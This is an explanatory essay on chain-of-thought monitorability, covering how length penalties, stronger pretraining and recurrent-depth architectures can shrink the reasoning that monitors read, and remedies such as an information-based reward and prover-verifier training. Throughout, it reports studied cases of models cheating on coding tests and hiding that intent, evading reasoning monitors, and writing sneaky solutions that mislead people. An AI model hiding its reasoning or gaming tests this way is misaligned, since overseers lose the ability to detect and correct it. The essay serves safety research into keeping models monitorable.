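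A complete record of a model's wording still leaves out any steps the model didn't write down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) examines two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. The first is how well the model can reason without a written chain of thought. The second is controllability, meaning how much the model can change its reasoning text, for instance when told to.

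Models that predicted text better after pretraining (lower base-model perplexity) also did better without written reasoning. Some architecture changes helped too, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could raise controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that reasoning text will become a weaker basis for monitoring as models get more intelligent.

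The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports log perplexities from OpenAI of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that produced important mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely ones, compared with 2.1 for the later model.

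Most of the improvement in pretraining is recent. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but a very large one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little test data. If the trend is real, o3's reasoning dates from before pretraining had improved much, so it may be a poor guide to how length pressure affects the newest models.

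As a model gets better at reasoning silently, a length penalty can remove text that was previously worth keeping. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of a set of problems without writing and 90 per cent with a trace of 200 tokens. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, the trace lowers the reward by 0.10 but raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.50, so training favours keeping it. Now suppose stronger pretraining raises the model's accuracy to 85 per cent without the trace and 92 per cent with it. The trace still lowers the reward by 0.10 but adds only 0.07 to the chance of a correct answer, so training favours dropping it. On problems where the model is equally accurate either way, dropping the trace loses none of the reward for correctness.

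A model that shortens its reasoning this way has less need for shorthand. The remaining text may be in good English, so neither a legibility score nor a search for odd words would reveal the change. The reasoning of newer models could therefore look more readable than o3's while giving an overseer less information.

Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that OpenAI's study followed models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked the loss of transparency partly to the wish to save computing power. The site also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with long reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model with short reasoning. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. A developer that wants to save computation therefore has a reason to choose the stronger model with shorter reasoning, even if it never adds a length penalty to the reward.

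Architecture can have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) reports that part of GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. In this design, according to Astral Codex Ten, data passes through some of the network's layers several times before the model writes its next token.

So far, models seem to have limited ability to hide their reasoning. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports that the model could evade monitors of its reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That would fit Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model has to write down its steps when a problem is hard enough. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the November study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning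 text were no better at evading a monitor.

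## Remedies that were tested: shortening reasoning while keeping it useful to readers

Gentler length rewards can keep a model accurate, but they don't measure what a reader learns from its reasoning. A developer who cares about what readers learn can reward longer reasoning or add training that rewards text readers can use. Researchers have tried both, but rarely with human readers.

### Paying for longer reasoning

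OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tested how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning in 24 environments. Some use planted hints, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests did. In others, the monitor must identify which of a few known solution routes the model took, or predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

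Models were generally easier to monitor when they thought longer. In almost every environment, monitors did much better with the reasoning than with only the model's actions and final output. On Scruples, a set of moral dilemmas used to test for flattery, the reasoning revealed very little.

These gains came from letting a model write more after training. But Xiong and colleagues found that longer limits during training could hold back monitorability even when they improved performance.

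OpenAI also tested whether a small model that reasons for longer is easier to monitor than a large model that reasons briefly. It trained a family of models whose pretraining computation spanned two orders of magnitude, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. At similar capability, measured by average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and Codeforces programming contest problems, the small model was generally easier to monitor. A larger network does more computation per token, so it may be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

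The smaller model can use more computation in total. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model a quarter of the size that needs six times as many tokens uses about 1.5 times the computation. The developer could instead use the extra 50 per cent to let the large model reason for longer, which would make it somewhat more capable. OpenAI found that choosing the small model gives up a little of that capability for much better monitorability, and calls this loss a monitorability tax. The comparison doesn't include how long each model takes to answer.

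OpenAI trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model was well off the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so in other kinds of work a smaller model might need even more reasoning to match a larger one.

Developers can use fewer tokens by keeping the reasoning short and asking the model a follow-up question. In preliminary tests on four of its models, OpenAI added a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" after the answer, with the original reasoning still in view. Giving the monitor the model's reasoning about this question improved monitorability, especially at low reasoning effort. Giving it only the model's reply helped less. This method uses extra tokens only on the responses a developer wants to inspect, but the developer still has to choose those responses and decide what to ask.

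### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train models to write reasoning that is informative about their own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which seeing the trace Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already has the prompt X:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

If a coding model cheats half the time, its reasoning provides 1 bit of information about cheating when it always shows whether the model will cheat, and none when cheating is equally common whatever the reasoning contains.

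To turn this into a reward, the model writes a group of traces and outputs for the same prompt. The program compares the probability of each output after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces in the group:

r = (1 / length of output) × [log π(o | x, z) − log(average of π(o | x, z′) over the group)]

Here π(o | x, z) is the probability that the model writes output o after prompt x and trace z. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average over the four traces is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3) = log 3, or about 1.1 nats. An output that is equally likely after every trace has a reward of zero.

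Within each group, every trace above the 75th percentile gets the same reward. Making an already informative trace more informative does not increase its reward, so training concentrates on uninformative traces.

Anwar and colleagues also limit how much the model may change the output that follows a given trace. They measure the change by the χ² divergence, which for original probabilities q and new probabilities p is

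Σ (p − q)² / q

Suppose that after a certain trace the original model writes honest code 90 per cent of the time and cheats 10 per cent of the time. A shift to 80 and 20 per cent gives a divergence of 0.11, while a shift to 10 and 90 per cent gives 7.1. The compression experiments set the limit at 0.5 or 1, which makes it hard for the model to give an old phrase a new meaning.

The reward has a weakness on problems with one clear answer. If four traces for the pens problem all lead to 17 with certainty, they get a reward of zero, however well they explain the sum. If two lead to 17 and two to 27, each gets log 2, or 0.69 nats. By itself, the reward can therefore favour inconsistent answers, which were a major reason Lewis-Lim and colleagues' models were hard to predict. The accuracy results below show no sign of this, but they wouldn't reveal inconsistency on questions without a correct answer.

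### Repairing a compressed model

To test the method on shortened reasoning, Anwar and colleagues first compressed GPT-OSS-120B by training it on GPQA's science questions. Their length penalty applied only when all eight answers to a question were correct, and only to answers longer than the median of the eight, so it could never make a wrong answer rank above a correct answer to the same question.

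They scored the reasoning with a method from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A language model rates the text from 0 to 4 on its legibility to a person and on its coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Anwar and colleagues combine the two ratings by taking the square root of their product. The table gives this combined score, with median lengths in tokens and accuracy in per cent. "Repair" is training with the information reward, and AIME covers the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

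| Model | GPQA-Diamond: tokens | Score | Accuracy | AIME: tokens | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 881 | 3.79 | 50.4 | 2,646 | 3.87 | 77.9 |
| 100 steps of compression | 367 | 3.62 | 46.5 | 1,583 | 3.73 | 60.8 |
| 200 steps of compression | 261 | 3.48 | 44.3 | 1,255 | 3.63 | 58.8 |
| 200 steps, then repair, limit 0.5 | 354 | 3.60 | 44.8 | 1,484 | 3.70 | 60.4 |
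| 200 steps, then repair, limit 1 | 384 | 3.66 | 46.6 | 1,637 | 3.69 | 64.2 |

Compression damaged content more than wording. On GPQA-Diamond, 200 steps lowered average coverage by 0.44, from 3.67 to just under 3.24. Average legibility fell by at most 0.26, because it cannot exceed 4 and was at least 3.74 after compression. That lower bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which average legibility is at least the square of the average combined score divided by average coverage. On AIME, coverage fell by 0.37 and legibility by at most 0.14.

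Another measurement suggests that the model removed text that affected its answer almost as readily as text that didn't. Anwar and colleagues split the GPQA traces into spans of about eight sentences and had the model finish its answer many times, starting from before and after each span. They counted a span as consequential if it changed the probability of the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Compression cut the average trace from 71 sentences to 24, but the share of consequential spans fell only from 29 to 26 per cent.

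With the limit at 1, the repair recovered 56 per cent of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80 per cent of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered 24 per cent of the lost score and kept 73 per cent of the savings.

Anwar and colleagues compare these results with a straight line between the original model and the compressed one. Most of the repaired models lie above the line, which means they recover a larger share of the lost score than they give up of the savings. But the version saved after 100 steps of compression also lies above the line, without any repair. Measured against the 200-step model, it keeps 83 per cent of the savings on GPQA-Diamond and avoids 44 per cent of the loss. On AIME it keeps 76 per cent of the savings and avoids 44 per cent of the loss, beating the repair with the limit at 1 on both measures. A developer could therefore have done about as well as the repair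 on GPQA-Diamond, and better on AIME, by stopping the compression earlier.

AIME is probably the better test, because the GPQA-Diamond questions are normally part of the larger set used here for training. The repaired model was slightly more accurate on AIME than the 100-step version, 64 per cent against 61, but 60 problems are too few for this difference to be strong evidence. The judge's scores also need some caution, because another comparison in the paper lists scores 0.16 to 0.19 lower for what appear to be the same repaired models. That gap is about as large as the repair's effect on GPQA-Diamond.

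The information reward also tends to make reasoning longer. It raised the uncompressed model's median reasoning length on GPQA-Diamond from 881 tokens to 1,269 with the limit at 1. In a smaller model, 50 training steps with the reward roughly doubled the length of reasoning about moral dilemmas, and further training lengthened it more. Anwar and colleagues applied the length penalty and the information reward one after the other, so their results don't show how a model trained with both at once would reason. They leave open whether the gains are compatible with concise reasoning.

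### Informative text and readable text

Mutual information measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, regardless of what the words mean. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a model that describes cheating whenever it will write honest code and describes honest work whenever it will cheat. If both happen equally often, the reasoning provides 1 bit of information about which it will do, the same as if the descriptions were true. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to benefit from the reasoning. The monitor may be unable to interpret the text, or may fail to recognise misbehaviour even when it can predict the output.

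The reward also uses the model's own probabilities, so it favours traces that the model itself can use, and a private code could score as well as English. The χ² limit discourages such codes by keeping each trace's meaning close to what it would mean to the original model, which was trained on human text. But the limit doesn't penalise notation the original model already understood, such as abbreviations or another language, so it protects against invented codes better than against ordinary shorthand.

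One experiment supports the idea that repaired reasoning keeps its old meaning. Anwar and colleagues repaired a small coding model that had learned to cheat on tests and hide the cheating. They gave the repaired model's reasoning to the unrepaired model and had it write the code. The unrepaired model solved 47.6 per cent of the tasks this way, against 48.2 per cent for the repaired model with the same reasoning. With its own reasoning, the unrepaired model solved only 12 per cent. The repaired reasoning evidently didn't depend on hidden meanings that only the repaired model could use.

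A model can also get the information reward by copying its output into its reasoning. The earlier paper raises this possibility and reports no sign of it. In another of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, however, a repaired model answers yes-or-no questions about product defects, and several printed traces end with "Final answer: yes." These traces also include the evidence for the answer, so they do more than copy it. But when the output is one word, stating that word in the reasoning could supply most of the mutual information without giving any reasons.

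The direct evidence about the readability of compressed reasoning comes from the judge, GPT-5.6-Luna. Emmons and colleagues checked their scoring method by deliberately degrading reasoning, but a capable judge may still follow steps that a person could not.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Earlier work on training models to write for another reader did include people. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems in a way a smaller model could check. The work predates the release of o1, and the reasoning was part of the solution the model produced.

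Training alternates between the two models. The small one, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The large one, the prover, is then told to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover gets the most reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, while a sneaky prover gets the most for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions and learns to detect subtler mistakes.

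When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the prover became very accurate, but people working under a time limit found its solutions hard to judge. Training with the verifier made the solutions easier to judge, with accuracy between that of the starting model and the correctness-only model. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although people played no part in the reward. But they got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method produces a model that is good at misleading people as well as one that is good at explaining.

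The prover's reward depends on correctness and the verifier's score, with no term for length. A length penalty would be simple to add and could favor concise prose over both repetition and shorthand. For the pens problem, suppose the verifier gives the full prose an invented score of 0.92, the concise prose 0.90 and the shorthand 0.60, with a penalty of 0.0005 per token. The rewards are then about 0.88, 0.89 and 0.59. The concise prose gets the highest reward because it omits the repetition, and the 12 tokens that shorthand would save are too few to make up for its lower score. If the verifier read shorthand easily, however, it could score it about as high as concise prose, and the penalty would then favor shorthand.

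Later experiments rewarded reasoning that helped a monitor reach the right verdict. MacDermott and colleagues found that this brought limited and inconsistent gains. Anwar and colleagues suggest that telling the model only whether the verdict was right gives it little guidance on how to change its reasoning. In the earlier information-theory paper, the information reward could preserve monitorability as well as a reward for correct verdicts, without requiring anyone to label outputs as good or bad.

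### Rewarding content without teaching concealment

Training on what the reasoning contains can backfire. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to read another's reasoning during coding tasks, and caught the second model exploiting flaws in the tests. When they tried to stop the exploits by penalising such "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour remained and the model learned to hide its intent, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Training on a verifier's score could backfire in the same way, since it rewards a model for convincing one particular reader.

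Anwar and colleagues reply that their reward contains no monitor, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. They don't claim that this guarantees safety, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model can learn to hide things in its reasoning even when the monitor used in training sees only the output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe output more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The information reward doesn't judge outputs either, so neither mechanism applies while it is the only reward. Combining it with ordinary safety training would reintroduce both mechanisms.

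Some tests in small, artificial settings support the reply. In one test from the earlier paper, a mathematics task accepted any negative number as correct, and the model also earned a reward for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, followed by a negative answer. Adding the information reward reduced this behavior.

The coding model that Anwar and colleagues repaired had learned to cheat in a similar way. Before the repair, it cheated in 86.3 per cent of its solutions, and the monitor caught 1.4 per cent of those. Afterwards, it cheated in 26.6 per cent, and the monitor caught 37.4 per cent of those. The share of solutions with undetected cheating fell from about 85 per cent to about 17 per cent, mostly because the model cheated less. Without the χ² limit, the model cheated even less often, but it solved only 21 per cent of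 the tasks correctly, compared with 49 per cent with the limit. The monitor also raised five times as many false alarms without the limit.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether their training made it easier for a model to manipulate its reasoning. They instructed the compressed and repaired models to write their reasoning under various constraints and counted how often the models complied. The original model complied 3.2 per cent of the time, and the version after 200 steps of compression complied 9.1 per cent of the time. Shorter text has fewer chances to break a rule, but after adjusting for length, the compressed model's rate was still 6.1 per cent, nearly twice the original. Repair made little further difference, with an adjusted rate of 6.0 or 7.0 per cent, depending on the χ² limit.

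Researchers had deliberately made all of these models conceal things or lose content. Anwar and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether the repair helps with failures that arise on their own in stronger agents, and whether it lasts through further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor.
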